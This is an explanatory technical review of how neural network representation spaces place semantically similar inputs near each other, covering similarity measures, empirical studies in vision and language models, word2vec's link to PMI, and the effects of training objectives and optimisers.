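# Why nearby points in a neural network's representations share meaning, and how training changes this

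## What a representation is and how nearness is measured

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into lists of numbers. After training, inputs whose lists lie close together usually mean similar things to people. Image search and recommendation systems rely on this regularity, and researchers disagree about what causes it.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the 2012 paper that introduced AlexNet, gives a well-known early example. The network had learned to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes. Its last hidden layer, just before the output, represents each image as 4,096 numbers. For each of five test photographs, the paper shows the six training photographs whose numbers were closest. The photographs closest to one of an elephant showed elephants in various poses, and those closest to one of a dog showed dogs in various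 poses. The retrieved photographs were generally not close to the test photographs when compared pixel by pixel.

The network was trained to predict correct class labels, with no term for distances in the hidden layer. Why did the elephants end up together anyway, and would this elephant have had the same six neighbours if the engineers had trained the network differently? Four possible explanations are the statistics of the data, the objective that training minimises, the architecture of the network, and the optimiser, which is the rule that updates the network's weights. We need exact definitions to distinguish between these explanations.

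### Layers, activations and representation vectors

A network is a chain of functions, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$. Each function is a layer of units called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation. For one input, the activations of all $D$ neurons in a layer form a vector in $\mathbb{R}^D$. This vector is the input's representation at that layer, and it is also called an embedding when it is the model's output. The $D$-dimensional space containing these vectors is the representation space. In a feedforward network, one layer's vector fully determines what the later layers compute. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) explains that this is why researchers typically look at a single layer.

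An input therefore has different neighbours at different layers. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, fed a web text about ice climbing to the language model Llama-3.1-8B and ranked 2,047 other texts by closeness to it. None of the ten nearest texts at layer 10 were among the ten nearest at layer 30.

### Distances, neighbours and overlap

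Two measures of closeness dominate. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line kind, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$d(u,v)=\sqrt{\sum_j (u_j-v_j)^2}, \qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it can rank neighbours differently from Euclidean distance. The point $(1,0)$ is nearer to $(1,1)$ in Euclidean distance than $(10,10)$ is, but $(10,10)$ has the higher cosine similarity because it points in the same direction as $(1,1)$. When all vectors have length one, the squared Euclidean distance equals $2-2\cos(u,v)$, so both measures rank neighbours identically.

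Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, set out which changes to a representation space matter. Rotating the space or reordering its neurons changes neither distances nor angles. Multiplying every vector by the same positive constant scales all distances equally, so each point keeps the same nearest neighbours. Stretching the space more along some directions than others generally changes both distances and angles. If the stretch is invertible, a following linear layer can undo it and leave the output unchanged, so two networks can compute the same function but differ in which inputs they place close together.

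$N_k(i)$ denotes the $k$ nearest neighbours of point $i$, not counting $i$ itself. Point $j$ can be in $N_k(i)$ without $i$ being in $N_k(j)$. Some points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues, 2020) reports that in a middle layer of the image classifier ResNet152, one picture appeared in 75,663 of 90,000 neighbourhoods. The hubs were mostly pictures of dots and blobs on nearly uniform backgrounds, so having a hub as a common neighbour is poor evidence that two points share meaning.

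Doimo and colleagues also give a formula for label agreement, the share of a point's neighbours that carry its own label $y_i$, averaged over all $N$ points:

$$\text{label agreement}=\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\{\,j\in N_k(i): y_j=y_i\,\}\bigr|.$$

To compare two representation spaces $f$ and $g$ of the same inputs, researchers often use mutual k-NN, the average share of neighbours that the two have in common:

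$$\text{mutual k-NN}(f,g)=\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|N_k^{f}(i)\cap N_k^{g}(i)\bigr|.$$

A small example has four photographs of dogs, A to D, and two of elephants, E and F. Each space has one dimension, so each representation is a single number, and $k=2$.

| Image | Position in space 1 | Position in space 2 | Neighbours in space 1 | Neighbours in space 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
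| A (dog) | 0 | 2 | B, C | C, D | 1 |
| B (dog) | 1 | 7 | A, C | A, C | 2 |
| C (dog) | 3 | 3 | A, B | A, D | 1 |
| D (dog) | 7 | 0 | B, C | A, C | 1 |
| E (elephant) | 20 | 20 | D, F | B, F | 1 |
| F (elephant) | 22 | 22 | D, E | B, E | 1 |

The shared neighbours total 7 out of a possible 12, so mutual k-NN is about 0.58. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives the formula $k/(N-1)$ for the average score of unrelated spaces, which is 0.4 here. Label agreement is 10 out of 12 in both spaces, the maximum possible when each elephant has only one fellow elephant. The two spaces keep dogs near dogs equally well but differ in which dogs are near each other, so unchanged label agreement does not show that the neighbours stayed the same.

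Multiplying every position in space 2 by a hundred would leave the score at 0.58, because it depends only on the ranking. The score does depend on $k$, which *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) keeps at 5 on the grounds that a much larger value would measure the global shape of the space. Results also depend on the choice of measure. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh and colleagues, adopted mutual k-NN after centred kernel alignment, a stricter score over all pairs of inputs, had shown only a very weak trend of alignment between models.

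Two similarly named terms are easily confused with this measure. The Jaccard version divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the union of the two lists instead of by $k$, and gives 0.44 on the table above. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes an older sense of "mutual nearest neighbours", in which the term refers to a pair of points, one from each of two sets, that are on each other's lists.

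### Two claims that sound like one

The elephant example suggests both that similar inputs get nearby representations and that nearby representations come from similar inputs. Neither claim implies the other. A network that sent every image to the same point would satisfy the first but not the second. A network could satisfy the second but not the first by placing elephant images in tight pairs, with each pair far from everything else. Every elephant image's nearest neighbour would then be another elephant image, though most elephant images would be far apart.

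Looking up nearest neighbours, as the AlexNet paper did, and measuring label agreement both test the second claim. Testing the first requires starting with pairs already known to be similar and measuring how far apart their representations are.

Both claims fail for inputs designed to break them. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) tested CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one space, and the related model ImageBind. They adjusted an image's pixels step by step until its representation nearly matched that of a chosen image of something else. The edited image looked identical to the original, but their representations were far apart.

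Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) challenged only the second claim in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from white noise and altered it until its activations at a chosen stage of the network nearly matched those of a natural photograph. People then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. For images made from the last stages of ten standard vision models, people did little better than chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Some changes to training or architecture made the images easier to recognise, but in every model tested, late-stage images remained much harder to recognise than natural ones.

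The elephant result still holds, because these inputs came from a deliberate search among all possible arrangements of pixels, and a collection of ordinary photographs will contain very few like them. But the second claim needs to be restricted to inputs that occur naturally. Measuring label agreement on a photograph collection already applies that restriction.

Claims about directions are separate from claims about nearness. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which Bau discusses, a concept such as the change from male to female corresponds to a consistent vector difference, so the step from "man" to "woman" runs parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". That could be true whichever words were nearest to "king", because stretching the space by different amounts along different axes keeps parallel steps parallel but can change which words are nearest.

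Nearness between representations also differs from nearness between weights. Each point in weight space stands for a whole network, with one coordinate for each parameter. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer and rewiring the next layer to match can move the network far in weight space, but it leaves every distance between representations unchanged.

### What experiments count as meaning

In this literature, "semantics" means whatever the experimenter could measure, most often a class label. Labels are easy to obtain and unambiguous, but they are coarse, since a bus and a wolf count as equally wrong neighbours for a dog. Doimo and colleagues capture some of the difference by using the ImageNet hierarchy, which groups the classes under broader headings such as animals and artifacts.

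Human judgement is a second standard of similarity. In some experiments people judge how alike two items are, and in others, like that of Feather and colleagues, researchers test only whether people can recognise an item. Researchers often count two words as similar if they occur in the same contexts. By that definition "hot" and "cold" are very similar, even though they are opposites.

The last standard is a shared attribute, such as colour, pose or topic, which is easy to misjudge in both directions. The layer-10 neighbours of Wolfram and Schein's ice-climbing text included news about Donald Trump, a Swedish prosecutor and a quiz on a baking show. These texts look unrelated, but seven of the ten neighbours were also neighbours in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, a different company's model. Many of the texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, a shared attribute that few people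 would call meaning.

### The training choices at issue

The objective is the quantity that training minimises. A supervised classifier like AlexNet learns to give the correct label a high probability. Trained for long enough, such networks can approach neural collapse, in which all examples of a class share one representation. An autoencoder learns without labels to reproduce its input from an internal code, which is usually smaller than the input. The AlexNet paper says that autoencoders applied to raw pixels tend to retrieve images with similar patterns of edges, whether or not the content is similar. Contrastive learning pulls together the representations of matched inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and pushes apart those of unmatched inputs. Of these three objectives, only the contrastive one refers directly to closeness between representations.

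The optimiser turns gradients into weight updates. The gradient $G$ gives, for each weight, how fast the objective rises as that weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes it on a small batch of examples and steps the opposite way, with the learning rate $\eta$ setting the size of the step:

$$W \leftarrow W-\eta\, G.$$

In practice SGD usually has momentum, meaning that it steps along a running average of recent gradients. Adam keeps such an average, $M$, together with a running average $S$ of the squared gradients, and divides one by the square root of the other, weight by weight:

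$$M \leftarrow \beta_1 M+(1-\beta_1)G,\qquad S \leftarrow \beta_2 S+(1-\beta_2)G^2,\qquad W \leftarrow W-\eta\,\frac{\hat M}{\sqrt{\hat S}+\epsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. As a result, a weight whose gradients are always tiny moves about as fast as one whose gradients are always large.

Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. As Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, write the rule, it factors the averaged gradient by singular value decomposition and then throws the singular values away:

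$$M=P\,\Sigma\,Q^{\top},\qquad W\leftarrow W-\eta\,P\,Q^{\top}.$$

The steps are now the same size in directions where the gradient was strong and where it was weak. Developers of large language models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 have adopted Muon because it needs fewer steps than AdamW, though *Gram Newton-Schulz* notes that each step takes more computation. PyTorch's *Muon*, the version in a widely used software library, accepts only the weight matrices of hidden layers and leaves biases and embeddings to a standard method such as AdamW. A network described as "trained with Muon" has therefore normally been trained with a combination of Muon and another method.

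Weight decay is a steady pull of the weights towards zero, with strength $\lambda$. The coupled form adds $\lambda W$ to the gradient before the optimiser does anything else. The decoupled form leaves the gradient alone and multiplies the weights by $(1-\eta\lambda)$. For plain SGD the two are the same thing, because $W-\eta(G+\lambda W)=(1-\eta\lambda)W-\eta G$. For Adam they come apart, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed, since Adam divides the added term by $\sqrt{\hat S}$ along with everything else. Suppose two weights both equal 1, with $\lambda=0.01$ and typical gradients of 10 and 0.1. Coupled decay pulls on the first with a force of roughly 0.001 and on the second with roughly 0.1. Decoupled decay pulls on both with 0.01. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that for optimisers of this kind no setting of the coupled form reproduces the decoupled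 one. AdamW is Adam with the decoupled form:

$$W \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)W-\eta\,\frac{\hat M}{\sqrt{\hat S}+\epsilon}.$$

Even with decoupled weight decay, the learning rate and the decay together affect how large the weights become. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (Chou, 2025) assumes that late in training the updates become independent of the weights, and derives a long-run squared length for the weight vector of about $\eta C/2\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the weight decay, and $C$ is the average squared size of an update before the learning rate scales it. On that account, doubling the learning rate has the same effect on the eventual size of the weights as halving the decay, so an experiment that varies only the learning rate also changes their size.

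## The evidence that neighbours share meaning

The 2012 AlexNet retrievals cover five photographs and include no score. To measure how often neighbours share meaning, researchers have to test many inputs and compare the result with a baseline, such as chance, raw pixels or an untrained network.

### Photographs and their class labels

Doimo and colleagues made such a count in 2020. They took 90,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes, and found each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours at successive layers of ResNet152, a network with roughly 150 layers. Only 299 of the other 89,999 photographs share a given photograph's class, so chance alone would give a label agreement of about 0.003.

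Label agreement stays low through most of the network. At layer 142 it is 0.10, which is thirty times chance, but 27 of the 30 neighbours still belong to other classes. Most of the rise comes in the last ten layers or so. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a doctoral thesis from 2022, gives values of 0.2 at layer 145, 0.5 at layer 148, 0.7 at layer 151 and 0.83 at the output. The late rise appears for a wide range of $k$ and becomes less distinct only when $k$ reaches 300, the size of a class.

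At layer 151, some photographs have neighbours almost entirely from their own class, while others still have almost none, so the average of 0.7 does not describe a typical photograph. Doimo and colleagues compare this to nucleation, the process by which a liquid starts to freeze around a few ordered seeds.

A photograph's neighbours also change abruptly at layer 142. From layer 10 until then, consecutive layers share about 95% of neighbours, and it takes 20 to 30 layers to replace half of them. At layer 142, almost half change in a single step. At layer 151, about 70% of neighbours have the right label but only 35% will still be neighbours at the output, so most neighbours come from the right class some layers before the final set of neighbours is in place.

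The middle layers contain information about class even before the late jump. Doimo trained linear classifiers on the activations of several layers, and their accuracy rose almost steadily with depth. A linear classifier can use the few directions in which classes differ and ignore the rest, whereas Euclidean distance counts every direction. A classifier can therefore easily read class from a layer where class has little effect on which photographs are close together.

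Broad categories form in earlier layers than fine ones. Doimo and colleagues looked for groups without using labels, by estimating how crowded the representation space is around each photograph and finding the peaks of density. The raw pixels form two main peaks, roughly one of light photographs and one of dark ones. This grouping is gone by layer 34. Two large peaks appear again at layer 97, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artifacts, and at layer 142 they still hold 97% of the photographs. They then break up, and layer 145 has peaks for related classes, such as several breeds of dog or several kinds of car. By layer 148 some peaks hold a single class, such as piggy banks, and from layer 152 there is about one peak per class.

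The division into animals and artifacts is rough. Doimo and colleagues scored it with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match, and the score peaked at 0.22. For two groups of equal size, that score would mean about 73% of photographs were in the correct group.

Broad categories also form before specific classes during training. Doimo found that after one pass through the training data, 90% of neighbours at the output already matched as animals or objects, compared with about 50% by chance. Agreement on the 300 classes developed more slowly, mostly during the first 13 of 90 passes.

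The output layer places the peaks for mammals near each other and apart from those for other animals, with similar breeds of dog closer still. Nothing in the training labels or the objective favours this arrangement, since mistaking a Samoyed for another dog counts as no better than mistaking it for a minivan. Doimo and colleagues attribute the arrangement to related animals looking alike. Neighbours of different classes may therefore share appearance rather than meaning, though the two often go together.

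All 90,000 photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so ResNet152 had already learned their labels. High agreement at its output therefore partly reflects successful training. Doimo's measurements of Image GPT avoid this problem because that model learned to generate images without labels. Its label agreement rises to 0.35 at layer 20 and falls to zero by the last layer. A copy of AlexNet, which did learn from labels, reaches 0.37 at its output. On average, then, only about 11 of a photograph's 30 nearest neighbours in AlexNet's output belong to its class, which is useful context for the 2012 demonstration.

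When and how sharply agreement rises depends on the network. In VGG19, an older convolutional classifier, agreement rises late, as it does in ResNet152, and ends at 0.80. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, agreement rises more gradually. It levels off near 0.58 between blocks 15 and 19 of 24 and ends at 0.75. The transformer ends with lower agreement than VGG19 even though it is more accurate (85% against 74%), so label agreement is not simply a measure of accuracy.

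Label agreement also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, Doimo and colleagues found an agreement of 0.78 in the raw pixels. When they shrank the digits and moved them to random positions, this fell to about 0.17, compared with the 0.1 expected by chance for ten classes. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, agreement in ResNet152 starts to rise around layer 34 instead of layer 142. High agreement in a layer therefore means little without the raw-pixel figure for the same data.

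More recently, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) compared whole classes in *Semantic Depth Matters*. They trained eight convolutional and transformer networks on two datasets of 100 classes each. For each class, they took the weights leading to its output neuron as a template and computed the cosine similarity between templates. They then linked the most similar classes and looked up the closest common ancestor of each linked pair in WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns that runs from "entity" down to entries such as "Irish wolfhound". The linked classes shared ancestors well below the most general level. In networks where those ancestors were more specific, the template similarities also corresponded better to the network's mistakes. This extends the finding about related classes to newer architectures, but each template represents a whole class, so we can't use it to identify which photographs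 are neighbours.

### Human judgements of image patches

People can compare images more finely than class labels do, since the label is the same for a blurred elephant and a sharp one. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human judgements for a test called BAPPS. A person looks at a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, then picks the version closer to the original. Some distortions are ordinary, such as blur, noise, shifts and compression. Others come from neural networks, or from software for tasks such as sharpening or colouring images.

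To test a network, researchers compute the distance $d_0$ from the original to one version and the distance $d_1$ to the other. Each distance adds up squared differences between activations over several layers, so it does not belong to a single representation. If $p$ is the share of people who picked the second version, the network earns

$$s = p\,\mathbf{1}[d_0>d_1]+(1-p)\,\mathbf{1}[d_1>d_0]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[d_0=d_1],$$

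where each bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. Five people judge each patch in the test set. If four of them pick the second version, a network that also places it closer earns 0.8, and a network that places the first version closer earns 0.2. The BAPPS score is the average of $s$ multiplied by 100.

A coin toss scores 50, and nothing can score 100 because people disagree with one another. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, give the human ceiling as 73.9. This is a natural reference point, but a measure can exceed it: in their simulation, one that always sided with the majority scored about 80. The table lists the scores they report for earlier measures and shows where each falls between a coin toss and the human ceiling.

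| Measure | BAPPS score | Position between coin toss and human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50.0 | 0% |
| FSIMc, the best hand-made measure | 63.8 | 58% |
| Untrained network | 64.3 | 60% |
| VGG | 67.0 | 71% |
| AlexNet | 68.9 | 79% |
| Human ceiling | 73.9 | 100% |

AlexNet scores 19 points above chance, on a usable range only 24 points wide. A network with random weights already scores 14 points above chance. If that network is a fair stand-in for an untrained AlexNet, training adds 4.6 points, or about a fifth of the range. Even a one-point difference is therefore important, since it is more than a fifth of what training adds.

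Zhang and colleagues took the gap between trained and untrained networks as evidence that architecture alone does not explain the match with human judgement. The results support this, but much of the match needs no training. The kind of training seems to matter less. The best networks trained without human labels, for instance by solving puzzles made from pieces of an image, did about as well as classifiers.

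The figure of 63.8 for hand-made measures dates from the original test. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) has since questioned whether matching human preferences requires deep features. It proposes a distance based on linear prediction that uses no features from a deep network.

BAPPS is better evidence about perception than about meaning. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly so that the content of a scene would not influence the judgements. A high score shows that the distances between slightly damaged copies of a patch match how different they look, but not that pictures of different elephants lie close together. Odd-one-out tests, in which people pick the least similar of three objects, come closer to testing that. Networks that classify better can even score worse on BAPPS, as happened among the 722 networks that Kumar and colleagues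 trained once accuracy passed a modest level.

### Words and pieces of words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first looks up a learned vector for each one. This vector, called the token embedding, is the same wherever the token occurs, much as older systems such as word2vec have a single vector for each word. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) lists the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen tokens in GPT2-medium, a small, older model. Some tokens had neighbours with related meanings, some had neighbours with similar spelling, and some had neighbours with no visible connection to them.

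Lee and colleagues found that these differences are associated with the local intrinsic dimension, a measure of how many directions the nearby points spread out in. For each token, they took its 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the principal components (the directions of greatest spread) needed to cover 95% of the variance. As a baseline, they did the same for 1,000 random vectors placed among the token embeddings, which needed an average of 605 ± 7.3 components.

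| Starting point | Local intrinsic dimension | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54 |
| police | 577 | cops, Officers, NYPD |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota |
| Random vector | 605 | ranch, Station, bet |
| Pharma | 613 | Pharmaceutical, Drug, Doctors |
| Z | 616 | ze, zig, zipper |
| oit | 635 | Ire, mathemat, FontSize |

Tokens whose dimension is below the baseline tend to have coherent neighbours, while those above it often do not. There are exceptions. "Nissan" lies within the margin of the random vectors and "Pharma" lies above their average, yet both have related neighbours. One likely reason is that the dimension describes 1,200 neighbours, while the lists show only the closest few. A vocabulary can contain a tight group of car makers, but not 1,200 of them. Lee and colleagues also judged coherence by eye, and their published list has only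 fourteen tokens, so the dimension is at best a rough guide to whether a token's neighbours share meaning.

Later layers turn token embeddings into hidden states, representations that also depend on the surrounding text. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the neighbours of a word's hidden state match the associations the same model gives in its text output. The researchers gave eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters two tasks from psychology, using 5,000 common English nouns.

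In the forced-choice task, the model got a cue word and 16 candidates and had to pick the two most closely related to the cue. Over 313 trials, each cue appeared once with every other noun. In the free-association task, the model got only the cue and produced five words, 126 times per cue. The researchers counted two nouns as close if they drew similar patterns of responses, so "cat" and "dog" could be close because both often led to "pet", even if neither led to the other.

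With five neighbours per noun, the forced-choice and hidden-state lists shared 20% of their members, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. With 200 neighbours, they shared 29%, compared with 4% by chance. The overlap therefore fell from about two hundred times chance to about seven times. Free association did slightly worse, with 18% at five neighbours and less for larger neighbourhoods.

These overlaps are far above chance, but chance is a weak baseline here. FastText, a set of word vectors trained on web text, shares 15% of its neighbours with the hidden states at $k=5$, and the older language model BERT shares 16%. The model's own answers therefore predict its hidden-state neighbours only a little better than vectors from an unrelated system do. A consensus of the other seven models matched 51% of the hidden-state neighbours, so those neighbours are not random. Answers to word tasks seem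 to recover only part of a structure that the models largely share.

The surrounding text also affects the result. Schiekiera and colleagues correlated similarities over all pairs of nouns, which measures the whole space and not just neighbours. For forced choice, the correlation was 0.46 when the hidden states came from the task's instructions and 0.35 when the researchers averaged each noun's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences. They suggest that such averaging mixes different senses and topics. The correlation was also higher for frequent nouns (0.47) than for rare ones (0.37).

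All of this evidence compares a model with itself, so it does not establish that the neighbours match human associations. Model answers are a poor substitute for human ones. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) describes earlier findings that models give less varied associations than people do. In the same work, how often a model gave an association also predicted people's reaction times in word-recognition tasks less well than how often people gave it.

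### The open question of cause

Each of the four proposed causes could explain some of these results. MNIST digits have neighbours of the same class before a network processes them, which suggests that the data contributes. The random network's BAPPS score suggests that the architecture contributes, although FSIMc, which uses no network, scores within half a point of it. Image GPT shows that neighbours can share a class when the objective contains no labels. But it differs from AlexNet in both architecture and objective, so we cannot infer from their similar label agreement (0.35 and 0.37) how much the architecture or the objective contributes.

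Even in the comparison between datasets, where the architecture was fixed, the optimiser and length of training varied along with the data. Doimo and colleagues trained ResNet152 on the digits with Adam for 10 or 20 passes, and on CIFAR-10 with SGD and momentum for 120. For ImageNet they used an existing network. They attribute the earlier and smoother rise on the simpler datasets to the data, which is plausible, but the other differences may also have contributed. Separating these influences would require training the same network on each dataset with the same optimiser for a comparable length of time.

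## The view that the data's statistics set the neighbours

Linguists linked similarity in meaning to similarity in use decades before anyone trained a word embedding. *Distributional Structure* (Harris, 1954) defined a word's distribution as the sum of its environments, which are the arrangements of other words in which it appears. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) quotes Harris's central claim from a later printing, that if A and B differ more in meaning than A and C do, the distributions of A and B will often differ more too. Researchers call this the distributional hypothesis and usually shorten it to the statement that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts.

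Textbooks pair Harris with the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". *What company do words keep?*, by Brunila and LaViolette, argues that their theories were quite different. Harris dealt only with relations inside language, while Firth also considered the wider setting in which people use words. A network trained only on text can learn only from the relations inside language.

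The distributional hypothesis can explain neighbours once a model has to predict contexts. Suppose a model gives each word a vector and uses it to predict which other words are likely to appear nearby. Two words with the same contexts require the same predictions, and the simplest way to make those predictions is to give both words the same vector. On this view, the text's statistics determine the neighbours, and any model that predicts text well will recover them.

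Words that can replace each other share contexts, so they should get similar vectors even if they don't occur together. Sahlgren illustrates the difference with "the wolf is hungry", where "wolf" and "hungry" occur together, while "thirsty" could replace "hungry". Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" should also get similar vectors, as Sahlgren accepts, because they can replace each other too. Harris also warned that distribution and meaning do not match one to one, since accidents such as borrowing and sound change can leave a single word with several unrelated meanings.

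### How word2vec factorises a table of counts

*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) made the argument exact for word2vec. The version it analysed learns a vector $u_w$ for each word $w$ and a separate vector $v_c$ for each context word $c$. For every real pair of word and context word in the text, it draws $k$ fake pairs by keeping the word and picking a context word at random, with frequent words more likely. It estimates the probability that a pair is real as $\sigma(u_w\cdot v_c)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Training raises this probability for real pairs and lowers it for fake ones.

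Let $\#(w,c)$ be the number of times a pair occurs, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ the counts of its two members, and $|D|$ the number of pairs in total. The fake pairs will include $(w,c)$ about $k\,\#(w)\#(c)/|D|$ times. Writing $x$ for $u_w\cdot v_c$, the part of the objective that depends on this pair is

$$\ell(x)=\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x).$$

If the vectors have enough dimensions, every dot product can take its own best value regardless of the others. The best value is where the derivative is zero:

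$$\#(w,c)\,\sigma(-x)=k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\sigma(x).$$

Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^x$, taking logarithms gives

$$u_w\cdot v_c=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k.$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair, which in terms of probabilities is

$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}.$$

PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. It is positive for words that occur together more often than chance predicts, negative for words that do so less often, and zero for unrelated words. Word2vec's ideal solution factorises a table of PMI values, each lowered by $\log k$, into word vectors and context vectors, although word2vec never builds the table itself.

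In an invented example of 64 pairs, each an adjective directly before a noun, "hungry" and "wolf" each appear in 16 pairs. By chance, "hungry wolf" would occur $16\times16/64=4$ times. It occurs 10 times, so its PMI is $\log_2(10/4)=1.32$.

| | wolf | child | gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hungry | 10 (1.32) | 5 (0.32) | 1 (−3.00) | 16 |
| thirsty | 5 (0.32) | 10 (1.32) | 1 (−3.00) | 16 |
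| rusty | 1 (−3.00) | 1 (−3.00) | 30 (0.91) | 32 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

"Hungry" and "thirsty" never occur together, yet the cosine similarity of their PMI rows is 0.91. The figure for "hungry" and "rusty" is −0.54.

Compression brings the two words closer still. A singular value decomposition splits the PMI table into three patterns with strengths, or singular values, of about 5.5, 3.0 and 1.0. Only the weakest pattern separates "hungry" from "thirsty". A two-dimensional model that keeps the two strongest patterns therefore gives both words the same vector.

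The argument has a gap, because the formula fixes dot products between words and contexts, whereas neighbours depend on distances between words. If two words have identical PMI rows, their vectors must be identical, provided the context vectors span the space. If the rows are only similar, the distance is not fixed, because we can stretch the word vectors along one direction and shrink the context vectors to keep the dot products the same. Levy and Goldberg say they know of no formal proof that word2vec gives similar words similar vectors. They also found that the choice of stretch matters in practice. When they factorised a PMI table directly, splitting the singular values evenly between the word and context vectors worked much better on tests of meaning than putting them all into the word vectors.

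In real tables, most pairs of words never occur together, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. A common remedy is positive PMI, which replaces every negative value with zero. In the example, this lowers the similarity of "hungry" and "thirsty" from 0.91 to 0.46, because much of that similarity came from both words being rare before "gate". They are still each other's nearest neighbours.

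Levy and Goldberg tested how much word2vec adds to the counts. They built vectors from 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and compared the cosine similarities of word pairs with human ratings. On the WordSim353 test, the best rank correlation was 0.666 for word2vec and 0.687 for rows of positive PMI shifted by $\log k$. The PMI rows are computed from counts without layers or gradient descent, so this is strong evidence that the data alone can supply similarities of this quality. The two methods could still give a word different neighbours, because the test compares similarities only for chosen pairs.

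Training did make a difference on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest". Word2vec solved 63% of them, and the best count-based method solved 47%. Levy and Goldberg suspect that word2vec benefits from its objective, which gives frequent pairs more weight. Word2vec also only approximates the ideal factorisation. With $k=1$, its objective was 31% away from the optimum at 100 dimensions and 7% away at 1,000.

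### Contexts that share their next words

A language model predicts the next token from all the text before it, so the relevant table pairs single words with whole contexts. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) use a table $S$ with a row for each of the $V$ words in the vocabulary and a column for each distinct context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average to get a centred table $\tilde S$.

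Their analysis assumes that training can place each context's vector anywhere, that the vectors have at least $V$ dimensions, and that training runs almost indefinitely. Under these conditions, the word and context vectors settle into directions that closely follow the singular value decomposition of $\tilde S$. Earlier work proved this match in symmetric cases, and experiments support it more widely. The directions depend only on which words can follow each context, not on how often they do.

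For contexts $i$ and $j$ with sets of next words $\mathcal S_i$ and $\mathcal S_j$, the dot product of their columns in $\tilde S$ is

$$\tilde s_i\cdot\tilde s_j=|\mathcal S_i\cap\mathcal S_j|-\frac{|\mathcal S_i|\,|\mathcal S_j|}{V}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words and each context allows ten next words. Two contexts that share three next words score 2.9, and two that share none score −0.1. The dot products of the learned context vectors come from the matrix square root of the table of these scores, so sharing next words brings contexts closer together.

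Zhao and Thrampoulidis illustrate this with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest pattern in $\tilde S$ separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. "Grows roots" and "uses sunlight for food" describe the same organisms, so the trained model places these contexts near each other and near the names of plants.

The model also tends to learn stronger patterns earlier. In a simplified model with squared error and small starting weights, the time pattern $k$ takes to appear is proportional to $1/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is its singular value. If the adjective table followed this rule, the pattern separating "hungry" from "thirsty" would take about five and a half times as long to appear as the strongest one, and until then the two words would share a vector. In a small transformer trained on the organism sentences,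 the distinction between animals and plants emerged by epoch 20, while finer ones such as "lives in water" developed between epochs 40 and 200. Doimo found the same order, broad categories before specific ones, in an image classifier.

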